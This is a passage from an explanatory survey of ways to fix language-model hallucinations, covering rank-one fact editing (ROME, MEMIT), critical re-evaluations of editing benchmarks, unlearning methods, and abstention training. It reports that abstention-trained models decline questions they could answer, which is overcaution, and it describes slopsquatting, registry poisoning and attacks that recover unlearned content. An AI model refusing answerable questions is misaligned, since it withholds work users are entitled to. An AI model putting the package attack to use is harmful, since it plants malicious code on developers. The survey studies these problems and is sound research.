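Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. When the researchers held the feed-forward layers at their corrupted values, restoring a vector in the lowest layers no longer helped. They concluded that the middle feed-forward layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name, which fits the enrichment step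 described in the first section.

### A memory of keys and values

A feed-forward layer has two matrices. The first turns the input vector into a list of activations, and the second turns those into the layer's output. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) describes the pair as a memory with many entries. Each entry has a key in the first matrix, which responds to a pattern in the text, and a value in the second, which favors the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by how strongly its key responded.

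Meng and colleagues instead treat the whole second matrix, *W*, as the memory. The list of activations at the end of a subject's name is the key *k*, and the layer's output *v* = *Wk* is the value, which carries the subject's properties. They edit a fact by changing *W*, for example so that the Space Needle's key produces a value that leads the model to say the tower is in Paris.

### The simplest edit

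The subject's key is *k∗* and the desired value is *v∗*. The layer currently outputs *Wk∗*, which differs from the desired value by *v∗ − Wk∗*. The edit adds a matrix Δ to *W*, and Δ*k∗* must equal this difference.

Many matrices would do that, and the smallest is the natural choice. Each row of Δ must have a fixed dot product with *k∗*. Any part of the row at right angles to *k∗* adds nothing to that product and only makes the change larger, so the smallest possible row points along *k∗*. Its length follows from dividing by *k∗ᵀk∗*, the squared length of the key. Stacking the rows gives:

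*new W = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)k∗ᵀ ÷ (k∗ᵀk∗)*

Mathematicians call this a rank-one change, because every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector. Multiplying the new matrix by *k∗* gives *v∗*, as required. For any other key *k*, the output also moves:

*change for another key = (v∗ − Wk∗) × (k∗ᵀk) ÷ (k∗ᵀk∗)*

Suppose *k∗* is (1, 0) and correcting the fact means adding (2, −1) to the layer's output. A fact with the key (0, 1) has a dot product of zero with *k∗*, so the edit doesn't affect it. A fact with the key (0.6, 0.8) has a dot product of 0.6, so it receives 0.6 of the change, or (1.2, −0.6), even though the edit wasn't meant to change it. An edit to one fact therefore changes others in proportion to how similar their keys are. This is the same interference that meant fine-tuning on Bergadena could damage what the model had learned about Milan.

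### What ROME and MEMIT add

Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, is the method that Meng and colleagues built on this formula. It improves on the simplest edit by taking account of which keys the layer usually meets. They estimated a matrix *C*, which sums up how often keys point in each direction, from a sample of Wikipedia text, and used *C⁻¹k∗* in place of *k∗* as the direction of the change:

*new W = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ ÷ ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)*

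For example, if a layer has processed the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and the key (0.6, 0.8) ten times, the common key receives about 0.08 of the change instead of 0.6. But the rare key (0, 1), which the simplest edit did not affect, receives −0.65 of it. ROME protects the facts the model processes most often and shifts the disturbance to the others.

ROME also has to compute the key and the value. For the key, it averages the activations at the end of the subject's name across about 50 prompts that each begin with short random text. For the value, it searches for an output vector that makes the model predict the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The penalty is meant to keep the model describing the Space Needle as a tower.

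The researchers tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to which models initially assign low probability. The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL.

| | New answer beats the old one | The same on rephrased prompts | Similar subjects keep the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

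After ROME was used to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the edited model called him a physician in several contexts and still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy. The scoring is lenient, though, because an edit counts as a success if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would write something else.

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT, which solves for all the new facts together:

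*Δ = R K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹*

Here the columns of *K₁* are the new facts' keys, the columns of *R* are their shortfalls, and *C₀* stands for the old keys, multiplied by a number that sets how much they count. ROME fits the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT balances fitting the new facts against preserving the old ones. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, which in GPT-J were layers 3 to 8. The first layer makes up a sixth of the shortfall, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last makes up the rest.

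When MEMIT was used to insert 10,000 true facts into GPT-J, 96.7% of them became the model's top prediction. When ROME was applied 10,000 times in a row, 21.0% did, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 0.9%. With MEMIT, that accuracy was 26.6%.

### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether ROME's success means that the model keeps its facts in the middle feed-forward layers. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they ran causal tracing layer by layer, edited the fact at nine layers, and checked whether edits worked better where tracing had found the fact.

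Edits did not work better at the layers where tracing located a fact. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet the editing method ROME rewrote them at layer 6 with an average score of 99%, and scored more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, the tracing effect correlated slightly negatively with the edit's success (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. The researchers then compared ROME with three other editing methods or settings on five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Tracing never added more than 3.2% to the explained variance.

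Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a large enough addition at one layer may override what five or ten others have added. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, later found that ordinary training can also edit facts at many places in a model. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 facts at 160 places, one place at a time, in both attention and feed-forward parts, and nearly every place worked.

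Causal tracing may still correctly show where information flows during recall. Hase and colleagues accept that it revealed the importance of the last token of the subject's name, which is where ROME works best. But a successful edit is no evidence that the old answer was stored in the edited weights, or even that the model had stored an old answer. The formula requires only a key and a shortfall, and a shortfall exists whether the model learned a falsehood, learned nothing and guessed, or holds the right answer but failed to produce it. A successful local edit is therefore the weakest of the tests for a stored falsehood proposed in the first section.

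### Editing answers that were really wrong

CounterFact tests whether a model can be edited to accept falsehoods, which is useful for studying memory but is the reverse of correcting a hallucination. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found a different flaw in three popular tests built on true facts. Llama 2 7B answered 37% to 61% of the questions correctly before it was edited, so a score of 100% afterward doesn't mean that editing corrected every answer.

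The researchers built their own test, HalluEditBench, using only errors that the model being edited actually makes. They turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into questions with a single right answer, put them to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and kept the questions each model got wrong. There were between 12,619 and 14,366 of these per model. They then tried seven methods on about 2,000 of them for each model.

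Five of these methods change weights: ROME, MEMIT, two forms of fine-tuning a single layer (FT-L and FT-M), and LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the existing matrices. The other two leave the original weights unchanged. In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt. GRACE keeps a separate codebook beside one layer. When the model's internal activity on a question is close enough to a stored entry, GRACE swaps in the stored value.

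| Measure | Example, after correcting OpenAI's chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The original question | GRACE and in-context editing did best; FT-M corrected about 60% in two of the models |
| Generalization | The question rephrased, reversed, as yes-or-no or as multiple choice | Only in-context editing clearly helped; GRACE made all forms worse |
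| Portability | Where was OpenAI's chief scientist born? | In-context editing helped slightly; most other methods did worse than no edit |
| Locality | Who is OpenAI's chief executive? | In Llama 3 and Mistral, all methods but FT-M and in-context editing kept under 40% of answers |
| Robustness | The user says the answer is wrong, up to ten times | ROME and MEMIT held firm in Llama 3 and Mistral; GRACE and in-context editing gave way |

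FT-M had scored 100% or nearly 100% on all three older tests. MEMIT, which also fell well short here, had scored about 95% to 97%.

The rank-one formula may explain why the locality result looks much worse than ROME's on CounterFact. CounterFact tests locality on similar subjects, whose keys only partly overlap with the edited one, while HalluEditBench tests it with other questions about the same subject. The key comes from the subject's name, so OpenAI has nearly the same key whether the question is about its chief scientist or its chief executive. An edit to the chief scientist therefore applies almost in full to the question about the chief executive, and only the choice of value can keep that second answer from changing.

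Before any editing, the models answered some of the rephrased and reversed questions correctly, even though they had missed every original question. Luck explains part of this for the yes-or-no and multiple-choice forms, but some of these "verified hallucinations" were probably recall failures, in which the weights already held the fact to be inserted. That also explains how an edit can lower the score on other forms of a question, since it can disturb an answer the model could already give when asked differently.

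### What happens under ordinary questioning

HalluEditBench still tested each edit with the same question wording used to make it. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions from three standard collections, kept those that a model got wrong, and scored the edited model the way any other model is scored. Across six methods, editing corrected 38.5% of Llama 2 7B's errors, compared with the roughly 96% it would have scored under the usual rules for testing edits.

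The usual rules make the test easier in four ways. The test prompt is identical to the editing prompt. The tester uses teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the correct answer so far before it predicts each token, so that one mistake can't lead to another. The answer is cut off at the length of the right one. Partly correct answers get partial credit. Cutting the answer off made an especially large difference. With no instructions in the prompt, ROME's score in Llama 3 8B fell from 95% to 48% when the model had to end the answer itself. One edited model gave "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" as the first Nobel laureate in physics and then kept repeating the name. Another correctly gave 1 April as the date of April Fools' Day, then added that it ends at noon on 2 April. Some of the failures are therefore right answers with something wrong added, which is a milder fault than never learning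 the fact.

Developers would also need to make many corrections over time. The last two columns of the table show the results for Llama 2 7B after 1,000 successive edits. MEND uses a second network to predict the weight changes, and WISE stores new facts in an added memory.

| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | After 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated answers kept after 1,000 edits |
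|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100.0% |

GRACE, the best method on the edited question in HalluEditBench, is the worst on the realistic test. Its codebook responds only to activations close to a stored entry, so the edit ties the right answer to a particular wording, and the realistic test changes that wording by putting instructions before the question. In Llama 3 8B, adding the instructions cut GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2% even with teacher forcing, while FT-M lost only 6 points.

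*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already found that, over many edits, ROME and MEMIT first lose earlier edits slowly and then fail abruptly. Each edit slightly changes the layer's output for the keys of all the others, and the next edit starts from weights that are already slightly wrong. MEMIT did best when it made all its changes in a single batch, as its formula is designed for, but even then it corrected fewer than 30% of 1,000 errors in the realistic test.

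Several members of the same team have since defended one method, plain fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* attributes its poor record to how researchers had applied it. They trained on one fact until the model had memorized it, then moved on to the next and never went back, whereas ordinary fine-tuning passes through all the examples repeatedly. Switching to repeated passes raised FT-M's success on 1,000 facts from 75.3% to 99.7% in Llama 3 8B, and from 41.1% to 100% in Mistral 7B. Training on several facts at a time and choosing the layer carefully also reduced the damage to general abilities. The resulting method handled 100,000 edits, and it worked on models with up to 72 billion weights.

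This is a good answer to the objection that editing can't scale, but each new correction means training again on the accumulated list, which loses much of what made editing attractive. Rephrased questions also remain a problem. In Qwen2.5 7B, the repaired version of FT-M learned 99.9% of CounterFact's statements but gave the new answer to only 35.4% of rephrased prompts. The researchers had trained on only one wording of each fact, and they suggest adding more.

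### "Is" and "is not"

If an edit changes what a model has stored, the model's answers should also reflect the consequences of that change, starting with the simplest. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested two of these in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*. One CounterFact edit changes the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. After this edit, a model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it should not give that answer when the prompt ends in "is not".

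They tested nine methods, all related to ROME and MEMIT, with 2,000 edits in batches of 100. They also reversed the test by editing with the negated sentence. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B produced the edited word after editing with MEMIT.

| Data | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
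| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

The other eight methods gave similar results. Liu and colleagues conclude that editing relies on shortcuts, much as an attacker can change an image classifier's output with meaningless alterations to the picture. Word order offers a more specific explanation. The model reads "Danielle Darrieux" before it reaches "is" or "is not", so the key at the end of her name is identical in both sentences. The edit therefore puts "English" into the vector for her name whichever words follow, and only later layers could take the negation into account.

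Wiki-Counterfact is a partial exception to the paper's sweeping conclusion, which doesn't account for it. On that dataset, edited models rarely produced the edited word after "is not", but they still produced it often when the edit used the negated sentence. The test also lacks a comparison with unedited models, which have trouble with negation too. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models misjudge negated statements in general, and that inserting 1,000 negated facts by editing helped only slightly.

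In the second test, the researchers showed the edited model the full new statement and asked whether it was true or false. After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B produced 93.4% of CounterFact's new answers but labelled only 37.3% of the statements true. On the other three datasets, the score fell from 96.5% to 48.8%, from 58.0% to 13.6% and from 69.9% to 14.9%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model often labelled as false the claims it had just been edited to produce. In a few cases a method scored higher on the true-or-false test than on the original one, but mainly where most of the edits had failed the original test.

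These edits are like the false capitals that models learned to state in sentences but did not use in a game. Falsehoods implanted through thousands of varied documents went much deeper, and models applied and defended them.

### Methods and tests from 2026

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested directly whether the old answer remained after editing. They edited Llama 3 8B with three recent methods, then told it to answer from memory, choosing between its original answer, the new one and "uncertain". One edited model wrote "DC Universe", as intended, but chose its original answer, "New Gods", when given both options. They call this surface compliance, and it was common with all three methods, including one that had clearly raised the new answer's probability above the old one's. The best method, AlphaEdit, scored 96.2% with teacher forcing and 78.0%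 without it, and its models chose the new answer even less often in the multiple-choice test. They also found that editing the same fact repeatedly leaves traces that make later changes harder to undo.

AlphaEdit limits each change to directions that don't affect a sample of old keys, such as the key (0, 1) in the example above. *BetaEdit* (2026) extends this idea to as many as 10,000 edits in sequence, but it measures success on CounterFact and zsRE, and the re-evaluations had shown that the usual scores on both tests were inflated. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tries to improve inferences from an edited fact by writing the fact into several layers of GPT-J, but the model's overall scores clearly fell once six layers were edited.

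The usual checks, which test the edited facts and general ability, can also miss side effects. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) examined how a model resolves conflicts between its own memory and a document in the prompt. After 1,000 edits, one model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was unchanged. But on facts that nobody had edited, its error in judging when to rely on an answer was twenty times as high as after a matched random change to the weights. For a system that answers from documents, this may be the most serious side effect of editing, because it weakens the other main way of correcting the model.

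### When an edit is still reasonable

In *Knowledge Updating?*, He, Song and Sun (2025) argue that in-context editing, which puts corrections in the prompt, should replace changes to the weights altogether. They tested ten editing methods with between 10 and 100 edits and found none that did well on all four of their measures, which were the edited question, rephrasings of it, unrelated questions and inferences from the edit. Their alternative stores corrections in a list. For each question, a search finds the closest entries, and the model judges which are relevant enough to add to the prompt. This required no training and gave more balanced results across the four measures. A wrong entry is also easy to delete.

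Editing the weights makes most sense for a stored falsehood that is specific, important and easy to check, with a single right answer that won't change again soon. An example is a model that keeps naming a company's former chief scientist as the current one. The edit takes up no space in the prompt and works even when no list of correct facts is available. In HalluEditBench, corrections made by ROME and MEMIT also survived a user's objections more often than corrections placed in the prompt, in two of the three models. The developer should make such edits together, starting from the original weights, and then test rephrasings, true-or-false questions and other facts about the same subject. Reversed questions need a separate edit, because ROME stores "the Space Needle is in Seattle" separately from "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle". Editing also requires access to the weights, which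 users of most commercial models don't have.

Editing is a poor remedy for guesses. It could teach a model Adam Kalai's birthday, but the model would still invent one for the next person it had never read about, and no developer can list all such people in advance. Meng and colleagues also warned, when they introduced ROME, that even after a successful edit the model goes on producing plausible new "facts" with no basis in evidence. Editing isn't the first thing to try for a recall failure either, since asking a different question or letting the model think first may bring out the right answer without putting other facts at risk.

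Errors that come from a strong but accurate association, such as Barack Obama's link to Chicago, are an intermediate case. An edit can correct his birthplace, but it changes the vector for his name, so it could also damage the accurate link to Chicago.

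## Can unlearning remove a hallucination?

Unlearning is further training that lowers the probability of chosen content. Unlike editing, it can target a wrong answer without anyone knowing the right one. Researchers developed it to remove private or copyrighted text, originally aiming for a model that behaves as if it had never seen that text. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Unlearning*, argue that this aim is a poor fit for generative models, because retraining a model for comparison costs too much and a model may still paraphrase content after it stops reproducing the exact wording. They judge unlearning by the model's outputs instead. The model should stop producing the content and otherwise change as little as possible.

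Probabilities add up to one, so lowering the probability of a wrong answer raises the probability of other answers. Suppose a model asked about the Boardwalk club gives The Smiths 60%, another wrong band 25%, Oasis 10% and "I don't know" 5%. If training cuts the probability of The Smiths to almost zero and leaves the other logits alone, the second wrong band rises to about 62% and Oasis to only 25%. Greedy decoding then replaces one falsehood with another. Ruscio and Thompson's experiment suggests that this is common, since weakening the strongest wrong token rarely made the right one the top choice. An unlearning method therefore has to control which answer replaces the wrong one.

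### Pushing an answer down

Ordinary training changes the weights to lower the loss on a text, which makes the text more likely. Gradient ascent, the simplest form of unlearning, raises the loss instead. The loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the text's probability. It has no upper limit, so gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. Its updates are at least as strong for an answer with probability one in a million as for one with probability one half, and each update changes weights that other answers share.

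*Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) reports an attempt to remove harmful answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights. After about 200 batches of training, the loss on those answers had passed 60, meaning their probability was close to zero, yet the model still gave harmful replies with different wording. After about 1,000 batches it had stopped, but it also answered ordinary questions with nonsense. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it printed the label "Answer" repeatedly.

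Negative preference optimization, which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, weakens the push as it succeeds. It compares the wrong answer's current probability *p* with its probability *p₀* in the original model:

*loss = −log σ(−β × log(p ÷ p₀)) = log(1 + (p ÷ p₀)ᵝ)*

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the suppression. This loss has a floor of zero, which it approaches as the wrong answer disappears. Differentiating it gives the strength of the push compared with gradient ascent:

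*relative push = β × (p ÷ p₀)ᵝ ÷ (1 + (p ÷ p₀)ᵝ)*

With β at 1, the push starts at half the strength of gradient ascent. It falls to one eleventh of gradient ascent's strength when the answer is a tenth as likely as it was, and to about a hundredth when the answer is a hundredth as likely. This makes the model less likely to collapse, but the loss still doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

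### The first experiments on hallucinations

Yao, Xu and Liu also tried gradient ascent on false answers to deliberately misleading questions. To protect the model's other abilities, they penalized changes to its probabilities on TruthfulQA, which they treated as a set of ordinary questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if its text was clearly closer to a known false answer than to the correct one. The table compares results on the questions used in the unlearning with results on new questions from the same collection.

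| Model | Hallucinations, unlearned questions | Hallucinations, new questions | Distinct tokens in answers to new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 58.5% → 11% | 60% → 9% | 84% → 1% |
| OPT 2.7B | 60% → 10.5% | 55% → 9% | 84% → 1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.5% → 13% | 45.5% → 8.5% | 47% → 1% |

The last column shows that the models had mostly stopped giving answers and instead repeated a single character, which explains the results in the other two columns. Yao and colleagues accepted this because they considered nonsense less harmful than a falsehood and had given the model no examples of good answers.

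Hallucinations fell at least as far on new questions as on the ones used in training, although lowering the probability of one false answer should not affect a question about something else. Yao and colleagues explain that the model only has to learn which kind of question to leave unanswered, and the misleading questions differed in style from the ordinary ones. So the training taught a crude form of abstention, and the result is no evidence that it removed particular false facts from the models.

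In *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to control what the model says in place of the unlearned answer. They added a second loss that pulls the model's output toward the average representation of normal answers. In one of their examples, a model credits the tennis player Henri Leconte with 11 Grand Slam titles, and they wanted it to reply that it lacked the information. An average of normal answers can make the reply sound reasonable, but the average contains no information about Leconte.

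### Software packages that do not exist

Invented software packages are a better target, because a program can check whether each one exists. A package is a bundle of reusable code, and Python programmers usually install packages by name from a public registry called PyPI. When someone asks a model for a script that draws a chart, the script may import matplotlib, a real package, and an invented one such as "quickplot".

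Such an error would normally just stop the script from running. But anyone can publish on PyPI, so an attacker can collect the package names that models invent, register one and upload malicious code under it. The next developer or coding agent that follows the model's advice installs the attacker's code. This attack, known as slopsquatting, works only if models repeatedly invent the same names.

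*LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Aleksandr Churilov, which found a large set of invented names produced by every frontier model tested. Churilov also found that hallucination rates had not improved since the first large study of the problem.

One of their examples suggests why names recur. The prompt asked for a web framework that supports WSGI and ASGI, two real standards for connecting Python programs to web servers. The model gave a high probability to packages called "wsgi" and "asgi", which their check marked as nonexistent. A name with a high probability will recur across runs, and other models given the same prompt are likely to turn the same real terms into package names. These names can recur without any false statement in the training text, as Ravichander and colleagues' search for such names also suggested.

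### Adaptive Unlearning

Spracklen and colleagues developed a method called Adaptive Unlearning to suppress these names. It starts from 20 coding prompts, each of which had led the model to name at least one real and one invented package. The model writes code for each prompt, then answers a separate question about which packages the code needs. A program looks up every name in a saved copy of PyPI and sorts the answer's tokens into three groups. If the answer is "You need matplotlib and quickplot", training raises the probability of "matplotlib" with the ordinary loss, lowers that of "quickplot" with negative preference optimization, and holds the remaining words steady:

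*total loss = 1.00 × loss on real names + 1.25 × suppression loss on invented names + 1.00 × loss on all other tokens*

The third term was essential. In an early version that left out the other tokens, the model's coding ability fell sharply and some outputs never ended.

The model trains on one batch of its own answers for many passes before producing a new batch. The hallucination rate stayed at 13.8% with one pass per batch, compared with 4.0% with 14 passes. The method also needs new prompts, since a model could learn to stop inventing names only on the original 20. Once a prompt no longer produces invented names, or has been through five batches, the model rewrites it. Training without rewrites left the hallucination rate above 10%, while six rewrites per prompt brought it down to 3.9% and ten did worse than six.

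Spracklen and colleagues tested three alternatives on two DeepSeek coding models. They applied the first two, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, to the invented names. The third, partial model collapse, repeatedly trains a model on a selection of its own outputs until its answers become less varied. Each cell gives the share of package names that were invented, then the average score on four coding benchmarks.

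| Method | 7B model: invented names, coding score | 16B model: invented names, coding score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.2%, 67.0 | 27.8%, 77.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2%, 67.0 | 13.8%, 77.4 |
| Negative preference optimization | 14.2%, 66.1 | 17.6%, 76.2 |
| Partial model collapse | 11.8%, 51.7 | 16.7%, 67.8 |
| Adaptive Unlearning | 2.6%, 68.6 | 6.1%, 73.2 |

The smaller model invented 88% fewer names and did slightly better at coding. The larger one invented 78% fewer but scored 4.2 points lower at coding. Gradient ascent only halved the larger model's invented names, but it did not hurt its coding. The larger model uses only part of its network for each token, and Spracklen and colleagues suspect that this scattered the training signal, but they did not test the idea.

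The comparison also favors the new method in some respects. Adaptive Unlearning trained on up to ten fresh batches of answers, while gradient ascent and negative preference optimization trained on one. The effect persisted on the 40 test prompts, but these were rewordings of the 20 training prompts, so they don't show that it extends to new programming tasks. The training also changed more than the model's answers about packages. In the smaller model, output probabilities shifted 18 times as much on package questions as on code, but the shift on general instructions was about 70% as large as on package questions.

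Removing one loss at a time shows that reinforcing real names matters as well as suppressing invented ones. In the smaller model, the hallucination rate was 12.4% with suppression alone, 12.1% with reinforcement alone, and 2.6% with both. In the larger model, suppression alone brought the rate to 7.1%, but the coding score fell to 62.0. On the web framework prompt, the probabilities of "wsgi" and "asgi" fell toward zero, while the probability of uvicorn, a real package, rose from almost zero to nearly one.

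### What the registry provides

A PyPI lookup shows, with little effort and no human review, which tokens training should make less likely and which more likely. Package names also help because they are distinct from the surrounding text. Spracklen and colleagues expect the method to work in other fields with a similar check, including bibliographic databases and API specifications, but they exclude open-ended factual claims.

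Checking a registry confirms only that a package name exists, so a model can still pass by recommending a real but useless package. The same gap would matter more for references. Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write. The title was real, so searching for it alone would not have caught the error. The check would also have to confirm that the named author wrote the paper.

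An attacker can also defeat the check by registering an invented name before the lookup runs. The lookup then marks the name as real, and training reinforces it instead of suppressing it. Spracklen and colleagues therefore recommend using an audited copy of the registry.

If a registry is available when the model is in use, a simpler defense is to look up each package name before installing anything. This catches every unregistered name, including the 2.6% that remain after unlearning. Spracklen and colleagues object that lookups add delay, that a model may invent another name on its second try, and that many people will run the model without any check. These are good reasons to use both lookups and unlearning.

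Adam Kalai's birthday has none of these advantages. No public registry lists everyone's date of birth, and a developer who had one could supply the date directly. If 1 January were suppressed, the model would give another wrong date. With packages, the model can usually produce a real name that fits the task, which training can reinforce, but for a fact it never learned, the only good answer it can produce is that it doesn't know. In longer answers, a falsehood may also be spread over a whole clause in which each word is harmless by itself.

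### Using hallucinations to find what to remove

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, replace the registry with retrieved documents. Their method selects 512 prompts on which the model is uncertain or the documents offer little support, and has the model answer each one. A second model then judges whether the documents support each short stretch of the answer. The method also runs the model eight times with different random parts switched off, and takes the average probability of each token it wrote as a measure of consensus:

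*hallucination weight = σ(a × (1 − support) + b × (1 − consensus) − c)*

The constants *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each part counts. The method finds the feed-forward neurons that contributed most to tokens with a high weight and selects the top 1% in each layer. For each selected neuron, it then trains a setting that reduces the neuron's activity, and it penalizes changes to the model's other answers. This leaves the model's original weights unchanged.

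The share of unsupported text, as measured by a separate verifier, fell from 27.1% to 11.8%, but only to 14.5% when a fifth of the evidence was contradictory or out of date. Restoring the selected neurons' original activity brought back 63% of the removed behavior, compared with 9% for other neurons in the same layers, so the selected neurons do have a causal role. But two runs with different random seeds shared only about 60% of their selected neurons. The H-neurons were also unstable in this way.

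Zhang and colleagues present hallucinations as traces of "overfitted memories". The formula fits that description poorly, because it raises the weight when consensus is low, and low consensus is what one expects from a guess. A model that had really memorized a falsehood would repeat it each time, so only the documents could expose it. Their main tests also measure the removal of fictional biographies, copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge rather than hallucinations. They accept that missing knowledge may call for editing the model or supplying documents instead.

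### When unlearning creates a hallucination

Removing a true fact can leave a model as if it had never learned it. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Llama 2 model that had learned the biographies of fictional authors, including Evelyn Desmet, who was born in Brussels. One unlearning method subtracts the logits of a small assistant model trained on the content to be forgotten. After this method was applied, the model gave London as Desmet's birthplace. Similarly, Yao and colleagues mention that a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books might describe Harry Potter as an actor, writer or director.

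The Desmet case comes close to directly demonstrating guessing. After training suppressed a fact the model had learned, the model kept naming cities because the question still required a city as its answer. It named London, although no text had ever placed her there.

Tan and colleagues propose training small added modules that reduce the model's attention to the words that carry the fact. The resulting model answered "Nobody knows", and GPT-4, acting as judge, found hallucinations in none of its answers to the original questions and in 7% of its answers to rephrased ones. Counting "Nobody knows" as a success is generous, though, because it also claims that no one else knows the answer.

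Suppressed content is often still recoverable. After the logit subtraction, the forgotten tokens were still among the model's five most likely predictions about half the time. Tan and colleagues' method kept them out of the top five 97% of the time, but they acknowledge that traces may remain in the model's internal activity and that further training could bring the content back. When Zhang and colleagues tried to recover what their own method had removed, rephrased questions recovered 28% of it and attempts to trick the model recovered 38%. After negative preference optimization, the figures were 40% and 54%.

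If unlearning is meant to remove private data, it has failed seriously when a determined attacker can still recover a third of the content. For hallucinations, the figure for rephrased questions matters more, because hardly anyone tries to extract a falsehood such as a wrong birthday, while ordinary users often rephrase questions. If a suppressed falsehood returns under a new wording, it will mislead them as before.

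## Does training a model to abstain work, and what does it cost?

Developers can teach a model to say it doesn't know by fine-tuning it on examples where "I don't know" is the correct reply, or by using reinforcement learning with a reward that scores declining higher than a wrong answer. Both methods have cut errors sharply in open models, but they also make models decline questions they could have answered.

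### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

The standard form of the first method is R-Tuning, which Hanning Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024. The developer asks the model each training question, keeps the true answer in the training example if the model gets it right, and replaces it with "I don't know" if not. The developer then fine-tunes the model on these examples in the ordinary way.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, used a cautious form of abstention training as a baseline. They sampled 256 answers to each question and relabeled the question for abstention only if all of them were wrong. Across four sets of questions, this cut Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers from 53% to 34%, but it also cut right answers from 32% to 20%.

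When a model is trained to write "I don't know" for every question it fails, the target text is always the same, so the model can lower its training loss by writing it more often whatever the question. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used this training as a first step in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. About 60% of the model's answers became "I don't know", and later training could not reverse this. Wei and colleagues found an extreme case when they gave their R-Tuning model school mathematics problems. The original model solved 83%, but after training on factual questions it declined 91% and solved 2%.

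### Scoring three outcomes instead of two

Most recent work on abstention uses a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization. The model answers the same question several times, a judge scores each response, and training makes each response more or less likely according to its advantage:

*advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards*

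Suppose a model responds four times to the question about the Boardwalk club, giving one right answer and two wrong ones and declining once. A three-valued reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error, so the average is −0.25. A two-valued reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so the average is 0.25. The table shows the advantages before division by the standard deviation.

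| Response | Three-valued reward | Advantage | Two-valued reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| I don't know | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| The Smiths | −1 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Joy Division | −1 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.25 |

Training with the two-valued reward discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as The Smiths, and models soon stop declining to answer. Training with the three-valued reward strongly favors Oasis and slightly favors "I don't know".

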